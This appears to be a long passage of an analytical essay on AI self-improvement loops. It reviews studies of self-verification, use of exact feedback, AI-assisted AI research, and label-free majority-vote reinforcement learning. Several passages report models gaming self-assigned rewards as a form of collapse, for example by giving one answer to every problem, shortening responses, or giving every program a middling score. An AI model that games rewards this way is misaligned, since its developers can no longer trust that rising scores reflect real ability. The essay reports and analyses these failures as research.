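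Timing experiments, though, could not have shown the model that it was on the right track. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated the input size at which the proved running time of Anthropic's method beats that of the best earlier algorithms. For counting solutions when there are as many clauses as variables, the original version needs about 2^33858 clauses. Majdoddin's improvements reduce this to about 2^420, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Unless the model formalised intermediate steps, it had to judge for itself which unfinished arguments were worth pursuing.

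OpenAI's other reports from 2026 describe the same order of work. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company as saying that the model found the solutions first, using about $2,000 of computation in total. People then prepared manuscripts with its help, and formalisation came last. In September, OpenAI set agents to work on the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list of open questions. According to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents reached a resolution after about 88 hours, and Lean formalisation and verification took another 17.

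The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October had been checked less. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, most with a single prompt (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026). For the rest, the first outside check was a human reader. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). Readers could not have examined all 722 in a day, so the small number of withdrawals is not evidence of a low error rate.

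An earlier case shows how such mistakes get through. In February 2026, OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge (OpenAI, 2026). The company initially believed its attempt at problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians analysed it.

These cases support the view less than they seem to. Lean made the finished proofs trustworthy and would have let the companies discard failures, but in most cases it came too late to guide the search. The models had to build long, correct arguments largely by their own judgement, which is better evidence for the optimists about self-checking. Outside feedback may still have helped earlier, during training, because training in mathematics usually rewards answers that a program has matched to known ones.

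### Exact feedback that a model fails to use

Feedback helps only if the model can act on it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by giving 19 models perfect feedback on writing tasks. A program checked each draft exactly and listed everything that was still wrong, including how many words to add or cut. The model could revise up to eight times. The tasks came in three groups of 480. In the first, the text had to have a set number of words and keep certain phrases. In the second, particular words had to appear, often in particular positions. The third combined a set number of sentences with forbidden words or limits on sentence length. The table gives the share of tasks that selected models completed.

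| Model | Exact length | Required words | Sentence rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did much better than a Qwen model four times as large, so size does not explain the ranking. Better first drafts do not explain it either, because when Llama and three other small models revised identical drafts, Llama's success rate was between 42 and 77 points higher.

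The models differed in how they responded to a correction. Jiang and colleagues gave models the same draft with different requests from the program to cut or add words, and measured how much the length changed. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much and add too little. A related model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, typically left the length unchanged for requests ranging from cutting 10 words to adding 20.

Most failed runs also repeated an earlier draft exactly at least once. This happened in 85% of the failures on length, 79% of those on required words and 90% of those on sentence rules. The researchers took runs of two models that had begun to repeat themselves and deleted the earlier conversation, leaving only the task, the latest draft and the feedback. This made the next draft more likely to break the repetition, by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM-4 9B. But final success rose by only 11 and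 5 points, to 22% and 8%.

This result gives a sceptic useful evidence about most of the models but weak evidence about the best. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 almost never failed, so developers can overcome the problem, whatever its cause, for corrections as simple as these. That is less certain for harder tasks. In *OPT-BENCH*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models repeatedly improve their solutions to 20 machine-learning tasks and 10 hard computational problems, using feedback from each attempt. Stronger models made better use of the feedback, but their underlying ability limited how far they could improve, and even the best remained below human experts.

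### What a stricter check cannot add

Even a perfect checker can select only from what the model proposes. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, tested how much this limit matters in automated research. They fixed their hypothesis and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favorable result afterwards.

Their model proposed rules for two practical problems, scheduling factory orders and deciding how much computing work vehicles should send to roadside units. In each of 100 sessions per problem, it proposed 20 rules, and a random generator supplied another 20 for comparison. Three versions of a checker then filtered the same rules. The weak version did minimal screening, the standard one enforced all the constraints, and the strict one added a worst-case stress test. Among the rules that passed, each version kept the one that scored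 best on a training case, and the researchers scored that rule once on a new case.

The researchers had predicted that the model's advantage over random rules would grow as the checker became stricter, but it did not. The weak and standard checkers chose the same rule in all 100 scheduling sessions and in 99 of the 100 vehicle sessions. The strict checker changed the choice in 14 scheduling sessions and improved the result in 10 of them. On vehicles, it changed the choice in 23 sessions but improved the result in only one, and the model's average advantage fell from 0.10 to 0.06. In one session, the stress test rejected a rule that would have scored 0.52 on the new case, and the replacement scored zero.

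The proposals seem to have been the greater limit. In nearly half the sessions, the best of the 20 random rules beat the best of the model's 20. Adding the random rules to the model's own would have raised the average scheduling score by 1.52 units, several times the model's advantage over random rules. Adding them would not have helped on vehicles. The researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing the data.

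The test is narrower than its title suggests. The strict checker was not much stricter than the others. In a preliminary test it rejected 13 of 119 scheduling rules, while the standard checker rejected 2 and the weak one rejected none. All three versions also ranked the surviving rules by their score on the training case, which is itself substantial outside feedback. The experiment therefore measured how much another filter adds to a loop that already had a useful signal. The model was Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, one of the smallest in use. A model this weak is likely to be limited by the quality of its proposals long before it is limited by feedback, and this may be quite different for a model that can refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

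### Choices that feedback leaves to the engineer

Even with a capable model and an accurate score, someone has to decide what the model may change and which results it receives. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, think these decisions explain why loops that improve software automatically are popular in research but rare in practice. They cite a survey in which only 9% of agent systems used any automated optimisation. Their three case studies varied one decision each. In a further experiment that varied all three together, each decision affected performance.

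The starting program affected the results when a model had to improve machine-learning code for two prediction contests. In one contest, the best result from a program split into several functions beat 87% of the human leaderboard, while the best from a single-function program beat 73%. In the other, on house prices, the single-function program did better, beating 76% of the leaderboard compared with 55%. Each figure is the best of only five runs. In the first contest, the two designs had almost the same average accuracy, 79.65% and 79.69%, so luck probably accounts for some of the difference.

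There was also no general rule for how much of an attempt to show the model before it made a change. A model rewrote programs that play eight Atari games, either after every move or after a longer stretch of play. Longer stretches worked better in four games, including Space Invaders, where the reward for a shot comes only later. Updating after every move worked better in the other four. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, showing the model more examples before each change often brought faster progress at first, followed by a plateau. With fewer examples, progress was erratic but sometimes continued for longer.

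None of these difficulties comes from poor self-correction, and an agent could in principle try several settings and keep the best. Nie and colleagues give some reason to think this could work. Using one set of computer tasks, they worked out a simple rule for dividing a limited amount of text between making more attempts and keeping longer records of each. On a different set of software tasks, the rule came within 1% of the best setting they tried. But trying settings takes a lot of computation, because testing each one means running a whole loop.

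### Loops in AI research itself

Such a loop matters most in AI research, where a model could help to build a better model. This loop gets feedback from outside the model, because researchers and their agents train models, test them and measure the results. The weakness that Huang and colleagues found therefore need not stop it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that the loop will lose efficiency for other reasons, and that progress will be closer to linear than explosive.

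One reason is that agents are good at using feedback to lower a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a model with a lower error is not always more useful to people. Leading researchers balance many measures at once, and Lambert doubts that skill at optimising one measure carries over to balancing many. Another reason is that thousands of copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas, and they all wait for the same experiments and the same few people to direct them. He also expects people to keep deciding which projects get scarce computing power.

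Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest does not change, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does 80% of research work ten times faster, research overall becomes about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, research would be only five times faster. The argument holds only while a fixed share of the work remains unautomated. Lambert's case therefore rests on his judgement that experiments, computing budgets and research taste will remain bottlenecks, and Amdahl's law alone does not support that judgement.

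Google DeepMind's reports partly fit his picture. In October 2026, the company said that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. But in an interview that appeared on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

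Both statements can be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory needs more research effort just to keep its index rising at the same rate, and AI may be supplying much of the extra effort. In that case, the loop already contributes a great deal but has not yet produced acceleration. It is also possible that the company's opinion changed in a few weeks, or that Kavukcuoglu was describing faster releases rather than faster gains in capability. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know how quickly the same laboratory would have advanced without AI, but no laboratory runs the experiment that would show this.

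## Whether self-checking keeps pace with generation as models improve

An agent that gets outside feedback still has to choose between unfinished ideas by its own judgement, so it matters whether a model's judgement improves along with its ability to produce ideas. Optimists can cite Song and colleagues' finding that larger models remove a larger share of their own errors by filtering. Sceptics can cite Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), who found that, of two models, the one better at producing right answers also left more of them unchosen. These results measure different things, so they do not necessarily conflict.

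### Right answers that a model does not choose

Jain tested models on 86 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest in which every answer is a whole number, so a program can grade the answers exactly. Each model produced eight answers to a problem and then used its own judgement to select one. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced at least one right answer on 47 problems (54.7%) but selected a right one on only 36 (41.9%). On the other 11, it chose a wrong answer even though it had produced a right one.

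Sampling headroom is the difference between a model's accuracy on one attempt and the share of problems on which at least one of several attempts is right. GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of its headroom, and Google's Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. The stronger generator had the larger gap between how often it produced a right answer and how often it selected one.

These figures also imply how well GPT-5.4-mini does without any selection. Let s be its accuracy on a single attempt, in percent. Then:

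(41.9 − s) ÷ (54.7 − s) = 0.36

This gives s ≈ 35. The model's own judgement therefore raised its accuracy by about seven points, and a perfect judge would have added another 13. The seven-point gain is a positive generation-verification gap, as defined in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025).

Jain describes the shortfall as a structural ceiling on what a model can gain from judging itself, but there is little evidence for this. Comparing two models from different companies cannot establish a trend, because the models differ in much besides ability. The tests of outside checkers are also small, with only 86 problems. A stronger model from another family raised the selection score by 3.5 points (three more right answers), and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points (two fewer). Majority voting did not solve the problem either. With only eight attempts, a right answer that appears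 once has no advantage over a wrong answer that also appears once.

### How a shortfall can grow while judgement stays the same

The table shows two made-up models that each answer every question eight times and then choose one of their answers.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 30% | 50% |
| Right after choosing | 36% | 60% |
| At least one of eight attempts right | 45% | 75% |
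| Gain from choosing | 6 points | 10 points |
| Shortfall | 9 points | 15 points |
| Share of headroom recovered | 40% | 40% |
| Share of single-attempt errors removed | 9% | 20% |

The gain from choosing and the shortfall have both grown, so an optimist and a sceptic can each report a true result that supports their view. Song and colleagues' relative gap is similar to the share of errors removed, although they average it over questions. Jain's main measure is the shortfall. Both measures rise here even though each model recovers the same share of its headroom.

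Step 3 of the argument depends on the gain. The shortfall measures how much a perfect outside checker would add, so a larger shortfall does not mean that the model gains less without that checker. In the table, the stronger model's own choices are right more often than the weaker model's would be with a perfect checker.

The share of headroom recovered comes closest to measuring whether judgement has kept pace. It has a simple meaning when a model makes two attempts at each question, because judgement then matters only if one attempt is right and the other wrong. If the model picks the right one from such a pair with probability q, then:

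share of headroom recovered = 2q − 1

Picking by coin toss recovers nothing, while a model that picks correctly 70% of the time recovers 40%, regardless of how well it produces answers.

With more attempts, the share also depends on how many there are. In the earlier example, the model is right 30% of the time, and the checker accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the program submits a random accepted answer, or any answer when the checker accepts none, it recovers 40% of the headroom with two attempts, 29% with five and 24% with ten. The share falls even though the checker is equally good throughout, because extra attempts add headroom faster than the checker recovers it. Even with the number of attempts fixed at eight, for example, a right answer is easier to pick when seven are right than when only one is, and a stronger model will have more of the easy cases.

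### Reasoning models that gain little from a second look

Differences in measurement do not explain every conflict between studies. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured the same kind of gain as Song and colleagues in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They had 37 models judge their own and one another's answers to nine sets of problems. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained something from checking their own answers, but the stronger reasoning models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, gained almost nothing.

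Lu and colleagues offer the same explanation as Stav and colleagues, that reasoning models already check their work while they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older families. These counts are weak evidence, however, because analyses cited by Chen and colleagues found that most such passages look like checking but have little effect on the final answer. Lu and colleagues also limited solutions to 8,192 tokens and discarded any without a final answer. For models that think at length, this may have removed many of the hardest problems, where a second check would have had the most room to improve the answer.

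After reasoning training, the Qwen models solved more problems, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves. They did become more useful for checking answers from other model families. Lu and colleagues also found that a model accepted another model's errors more often when the two models' solutions were more alike.

A model may miss its own mistakes because it is lenient towards reasoning like its own, or because its remaining mistakes are hard for any model to see. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests whether models can judge each step of difficult mathematical solutions, has evidence for both explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching wrong steps in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. GPT-5 was also worst at catching wrong steps in Gemini's solutions, and did better on its own, so Gemini's mistakes were probably hard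 to see. But Gemini also accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions and only 85% of those in GPT-5's, which suggests that it accepts reasoning like its own more readily.

A small gain from self-checking can therefore occur because the model judges answers poorly or because it did most of its checking before it answered. The gain of about seven points in Jain's study need not conflict with these results. A 2026 model that solves only 54.7% of AIME problems in eight attempts probably had little time to reason before answering, which would have left more errors for a second check to catch.

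### Comparing answers in pairs

The gain also depends on how the model checks. In many experiments, the model scores each answer separately, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that these scores often bunch at the top of the scale. On one programming problem, a model gave 12 of its 16 solutions a perfect ten, and the one it selected was too slow for large inputs. On another, it gave the only correct solution an eight and a wrong one a ten. The model had no fixed standard for what deserved a ten, so the scores were hard to compare.

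Singh and colleagues instead showed the model two of its solutions at a time and had it rate both from one to ten. Comparing every possible pair would take 120 calls for 16 solutions, so they organised the comparisons like a chess tournament. The program first ensures that every solution has met a minimum number of others. It then pairs solutions with similar records, because those comparisons are the most informative. Each solution's final score is:

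score = sum of (weight × result) ÷ sum of weights

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The weight is the difference between the two ratings divided by nine, with a small minimum, so a narrow win counts less than a clear one.

Comparing solutions with each other, instead of scoring them separately, raised the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B on a set of programming contest problems from 66% to 73%, with 16 solutions to each problem. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, rose from 39% to 46%. Comparison also did better when both methods used the same number of model calls. With 64 calls in total, the smaller model averaged about 33% on programming tests with separate scores and 45% with comparisons.

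The largest improvement over a single attempt came on hard problems, where GPT-OSS-20B went from 40% to 64%. On easy problems it was already right 99% of the time, which left little room to improve. One would expect this pattern from a fairly good judge.

How much a model gains from checking its own work can depend on the method it uses. In a test on 300 reported bugs in Python projects, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight possible fixes for each bug, then chose one using only the bug report and the proposed changes, without running any code. Taking the first fix solved 26.3% of the bugs, scoring each fix separately solved 28.3%, and comparing the fixes with each other solved 33.3%. A better selection method may therefore remove part of the shortfall that remains with another.

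Comparing answers cannot replace every other check. A tournament produces a winner even if every answer is wrong, so winning does not show that an answer is correct and the loop can stop. Huang and Yang's olympiad system needed an absolute verdict on correctness to decide when to stop.

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and compare them at the same time, with rewards based on tests of the programs. Without safeguards, the model learned to give every program a middling score, which was never badly wrong, or to write empty programs that were easy to judge. The researchers therefore rewarded only confident scores close to the truth, and only on pairs with at least one correct program.

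In one of their comparisons, some models learned to judge programs that the original model had written before training began, while others learned to judge the programs they were currently writing. Those trained on current programs were better at selecting programs on all three tests. As a model improves, its mistakes change, and practice on its old mistakes becomes less useful. However, keeping the checker up to date required tests from outside the model, so the result does not show that a closed loop could do the same.

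### Three kinds of gap

The kind of task can matter as much as the model or the method. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three gaps, with different causes, between producing something and judging it.

The computational gap exists because some problems, such as Sudoku, are harder to solve than to check. The factual gap is like the difference between recalling a name and recognising it on a list. A model can verify a fact with a yes or no, but it has to generate the whole answer to produce one. The aesthetic gap is the ability to recognise excellent prose without being able to write it. Researchers can measure success exactly in the first two cases but not in the third, so a developer who lets a model select its own best essays has no exact way to check the selection.

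Lu and colleagues' results broadly fit this division. Checking helped more with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than with questions about science, society or everyday life.

As models improve, the factual gap can open and then close. In Davidson and colleagues' experiments with invented facts, it opened when a model could recognise a fact but not yet produce it, and generally closed once the model had seen the fact often enough to do both. A small factual gap can therefore mean that a model knows almost nothing about a subject or that it knows the subject thoroughly. The gap was not visible in the training loss, which developers normally watch, because the loss fell smoothly throughout.

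GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same pattern with real facts from 2002 to 2024. The researchers asked about a share index's closing values, which many sources report; basketball scores; and winning lottery numbers, which few people write about after the draw. The gap tended to close earlier for facts with more coverage, and it never fully closed for lottery numbers.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If the model could judge its own answers equally well, discarding the ones it rejected would raise accuracy from 50% to 87% among those it kept. The real gain would probably be much smaller, because a model's own wrong answers are ones that its memory already makes likely. That may be why Song and colleagues found almost no gain when models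 filtered their own answers to trivia questions.

Models also have trouble checking facts that have changed. In Davidson and colleagues' experiments, the models that still accepted an outdated fact as true had stopped giving it as an answer. The training text did not include a statement that the fact was now false, and real news often omits this too. On the weekly American song chart, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were better at rejecting a random top-ten song than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later. Extra reasoning left overall accuracy at checking facts about the same and made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

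### Knowing when not to answer

A model can also use its judgement to decline a question. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with questions from business, health, law, software and other fields, 3,000 of them in the current version according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

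A model's guessing rate is the share of questions it could not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer anyway. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the models tested, 53%, but a guessing rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026 there had been some progress. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was four points higher.

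The rate has not fallen steadily, though. In a November post, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, Artificial Analysis reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis had removed easy questions from the test in October, so the two Astra figures are not strictly comparable. Differences between companies are much larger. Artificial Analysis put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*), whereas its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

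The rate has to be read together with accuracy, because a model that refuses every question would score zero. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If this score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 imply that it answered 22% of all questions wrongly, a guessing rate of about 69%. On the same assumption, Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it was right on about 59% and wrong on 5%.

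Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but about 25% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's. Which model would work better in a loop depends on whether its answers are tested. If a reliable program tests each answer, a wrong guess does little harm and the extra correct answers are useful. In a closed loop, without such a test, later calls may treat a wrong guess as fact and build on it.

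## Whether training on self-assigned rewards builds ability that lasts

Training a model on its own answers reinforces its wrong guesses as well as its right ones. Step 4 of the argument depends on whether the benefits of this training add up over many rounds. Song and colleagues' filtering stopped improving the model within two or three rounds. Newer methods update the weights after every small batch of problems, often for hundreds of steps, so even a tiny gain per step could add up to a large one.

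### Rewarding the most common answer

The usual method is a form of label-free reinforcement learning:

1. A program draws a batch of problems without their answers, and the model responds to each problem many times.
2. For each problem, the program treats the most common final answer as if it were correct.
3. Responses that reach that answer earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0.
4. The program adjusts the weights to make the rewarded responses more likely, then draws the next batch.

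The updated model generates the next set of votes, so the labels can change during training. Other versions skip the vote and reward responses that the model is confident in, such as those made up of words to which it assigned high probability. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls all of these rewards intrinsic because they can be calculated from the model's own outputs and probabilities.

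The early results are surprisingly good. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on three sets of problems and tested it on other contests. With each set, accuracy at its peak was about double its starting level. On two of the sets, training on votes did as well as training on the true answers. On the hardest set, DAPO, with about 17,000 contest problems, training on votes reached 75% of the accuracy that true answers gave.

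### What the training does to a single problem

He and colleagues proved a theorem about where majority-vote training leads. The training they analyse maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model, and a number β sets the size of the penalty. If each update went all the way to the best possible model for the current labels, then:

new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

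With β = 1, each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by about 2.7, so a majority answer that starts with 40% of the probability moves to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Unlike a useful check, which multiplies the odds of right answers, this training multiplies the odds of the majority answer whether it is right or wrong. If it is right, accuracy on the problem rises from 40% to 93% in three updates. If it is wrong, and the right answer started with 30%, the right answer falls to 18%, then 8%, then 3%.

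Real updates achieve only part of the ideal update's progress. The probability of the initial majority answer still approaches 100% under the theorem's two assumptions. The first is that the majority answer stays the same throughout training, which is likely if each vote uses enough responses. The second is that every update makes at least some fixed fraction of the ideal update's progress. He and colleagues tested the prediction by training a model on four problems separately, with 1,024 responses per vote. None of the four majority answers changed, and their shares of the responses rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

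This is the sharpening that Huang, Block and colleagues described, and it can raise accuracy a good deal. After complete sharpening, a model always gives the answer that would have won a vote among its own answers before training. For Bay and Yearick's small model, that would raise accuracy on their problems from 27% to 45%, but no further. On harder problems the vote is wrong more often, and training on them directly would mostly reinforce mistakes.

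If a model learned each problem in isolation, its accuracy should rise to the level of the original vote and stop. But in real training runs, accuracy sometimes rises above that level, and with longer training it often falls below where it started.

### The rise and the collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and tested it on three other contests. At first, training on votes matched or beat training on true answers. Later, accuracy fell while the self-assigned reward kept rising, a pattern called collapse. They varied four training settings for each of five intrinsic rewards, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. With the most stable settings they found, collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

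Different rewards led to different failures. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each added word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest to fail, but a model can earn the full reward without solving anything by always giving the same answer to every problem, which makes every vote unanimous. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, accuracy with DAPO peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and the model later wrote near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

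Better starting models can train on their own rewards for longer before collapsing. A study by He and colleagues compared a small Qwen base model with a version that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. By step 200, the base model's rewards had almost no relation to whether its answers were correct, while the other model's rewards stayed more than 80% accurate throughout the run. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. The researchers therefore suggest using the time to collapse to choose which model to train, since the test takes little compute.

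When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, using a confidence reward and 100 passes over each, the results mostly matched what the theorem predicts. On 22 problems, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred. On the other three, its top answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

The effect on other problems was less predictable. The researchers trained the model separately on six problems where its most confident responses were mostly wrong, and it began to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. They also chose 32 training problems on which nearly every majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, yet accuracy on two other contests had improved.

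The model can't have learned correct answers from those labels. It may have learned to present its answers in the required format, which earlier researchers identified as a source of early gains. Qwen models have also improved under rewards unrelated to correctness. These results show that training on wrong labels can help, but they are weak evidence that it teaches better reasoning.

Whether the model collapsed also depended on the number of training problems. Over 600 steps with the same batch size, it collapsed when trained on 512 or more problems but not on 128 or fewer. A theorem about a single problem cannot explain this difference, so it must come from how problems affect one another through the weights they share.

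### Wrong labels that cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, examined these effects by comparing whole updates. At each step, every problem in the batch contributes a proposed change to the weights, and the program applies the sum. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem, and it does damage only if many wrong labels push the weights in the same direction.

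They split the update into two parts:

update from votes = (1 − shrinkage) × update from true answers + misdirection

Shrinkage shortens the training step without changing its direction. Misdirection is the part of the step at right angles to the update that true answers would give, and its size depends on how the errors add up. When errors contribute in a common direction, their total grows in proportion to the number of problems. Unrelated contributions partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of that number. In a batch of 256, the common part is 256 times one problem's share of it, while the unrelated part is only about 16 times a single contribution. Large batches therefore remove most of the misdirection from unrelated errors, even if there are many of them, but no batch size removes the misdirection from errors that share a direction.

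To test this, Wilson and colleagues took one set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and calculated the updates that different rewards would produce. The last column gives the estimated cosine between each update and the update from rewards based on true answers. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative value means they point in partly opposite directions. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

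| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Cosine with the true-answer update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True answers, with random errors | 20% | 1.01 |
| True answers, with errors that depend on length | 20% | 0.29 |
| True answers, with errors that depend on length | 31% | −0.13 |

Length-dependent errors marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. At a rate of 20%, these errors ruined training, while random errors did no harm. Majority voting's errors behaved like random ones in all five Qwen and Llama models the researchers examined.

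Training on some problems can therefore correct a model's answers to others. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes for 20 steps, with 256 problems in each batch. In the first batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but by their calculation the update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them. They also tracked 134 of the hardest problems in a separate test set. The majority answer was wrong on 66 of these before training and right on 13 of those 66 afterward, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would change. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

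The improvement in the majority vote is better evidence for step 4 than a rise in single-attempt accuracy would be. It also means the theorem's assumption of a stable majority can fail when a model trains on many problems together. Training can help with some problems that the model's own vote initially got wrong, but 53 of those 66 problems still had a wrong majority afterward, and the test problems weren't necessarily harder than the training ones.

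Training on true answers still produced a better model than training on votes. On the full test set of 500 problems, accuracy by a vote of 64 responses rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on votes, and to 84.5% after training on true answers. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 24 and 26 points, respectively. Training on votes therefore achieved about nine tenths of the gain from true answers on a single attempt, but only about a quarter of the gain in the vote. Training on its own labels mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answers it could already have found by voting.

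The updates agree so well that it is puzzling how much the results differ. Doubling the batch did not clearly close the gap. Errors that build up between steps may partly explain it. Over nine steps, the accumulated error grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors at each step were independent. A shared bias too small to matter in one update could matter over hundreds, but these runs were too short to show it.

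### How a shared bias takes over

In Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, a mathematical model shows how such a bias could grow into collapse. Each of N problems has two possible answers. The model's preference on a problem, measured in log odds, is:

preference = the problem's own part + λ × a part shared by all problems

The shared part stands for anything that shifts every answer the same way, such as a bias towards a particular number or towards short answers, and λ is the strength of its influence. Training adjusts the shared part on every problem, but a problem's own part only when that problem comes up.

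Suppose that chance gives the shared part a slight lean towards one answer. While the model is still undecided on most problems, the lean tips some votes, and the reward for those votes makes the lean larger. Once most problems have settled firmly on their own answers, the lean has little effect and dies away. The outcome is a race between the two processes. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle, while the shared lean grows as fast as before. Collapse occurs above a critical number of problems:

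critical number ≈ ln(1/δ) ÷ (λ² × G)

Here δ is the size of the initial lean that arises by chance, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Doubling the shared influence λ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter of its value.

In one set of simulations, the initial majority was right on 80% of problems, and each preferred answer started with a probability of 62%. With λ = 0.1, the critical number was about 540. Below it, the model settled on an answer to each problem separately, and accuracy stayed near 80%. Above it, the model gave the same answer to every problem. This earned almost the full reward, but accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance.

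Ding also trained a small neural network to judge which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. One version of the network could not shift all its answers in the same direction, and it never collapsed. When Ding added a shared shift back, collapse returned. This is good evidence that collapse in this network required answers to shift in the same direction, and it fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors are dangerous when they align.

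The theory does not yet reliably predict how many problems are safe. Ding did not test it on a pretrained language model, and measurements of the small network before training underestimated the risk. For one version, these measurements implied that almost no problem was uncertain enough for a bias to grow, but 17 of the 42 runs collapsed.

If the theory is right, harder problems are riskier because they leave the model undecided for longer. Consistent with this, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports that collapse came sooner on DAPO than on an easier set. This is a serious difficulty for step 4, since a loop can keep improving only if it moves to harder problems.

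### Ways to delay collapse

A developer can stop training before accuracy falls, but has to know when to stop. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to find when accuracy peaked. This is very little external feedback, but it means the loop is no longer closed. The researchers also tried training without any true answers, using only the easiest third of the problems, chosen by how often the most common answer appeared. The model kept improving through three passes and became about as accurate as one trained on the whole set with true answers.

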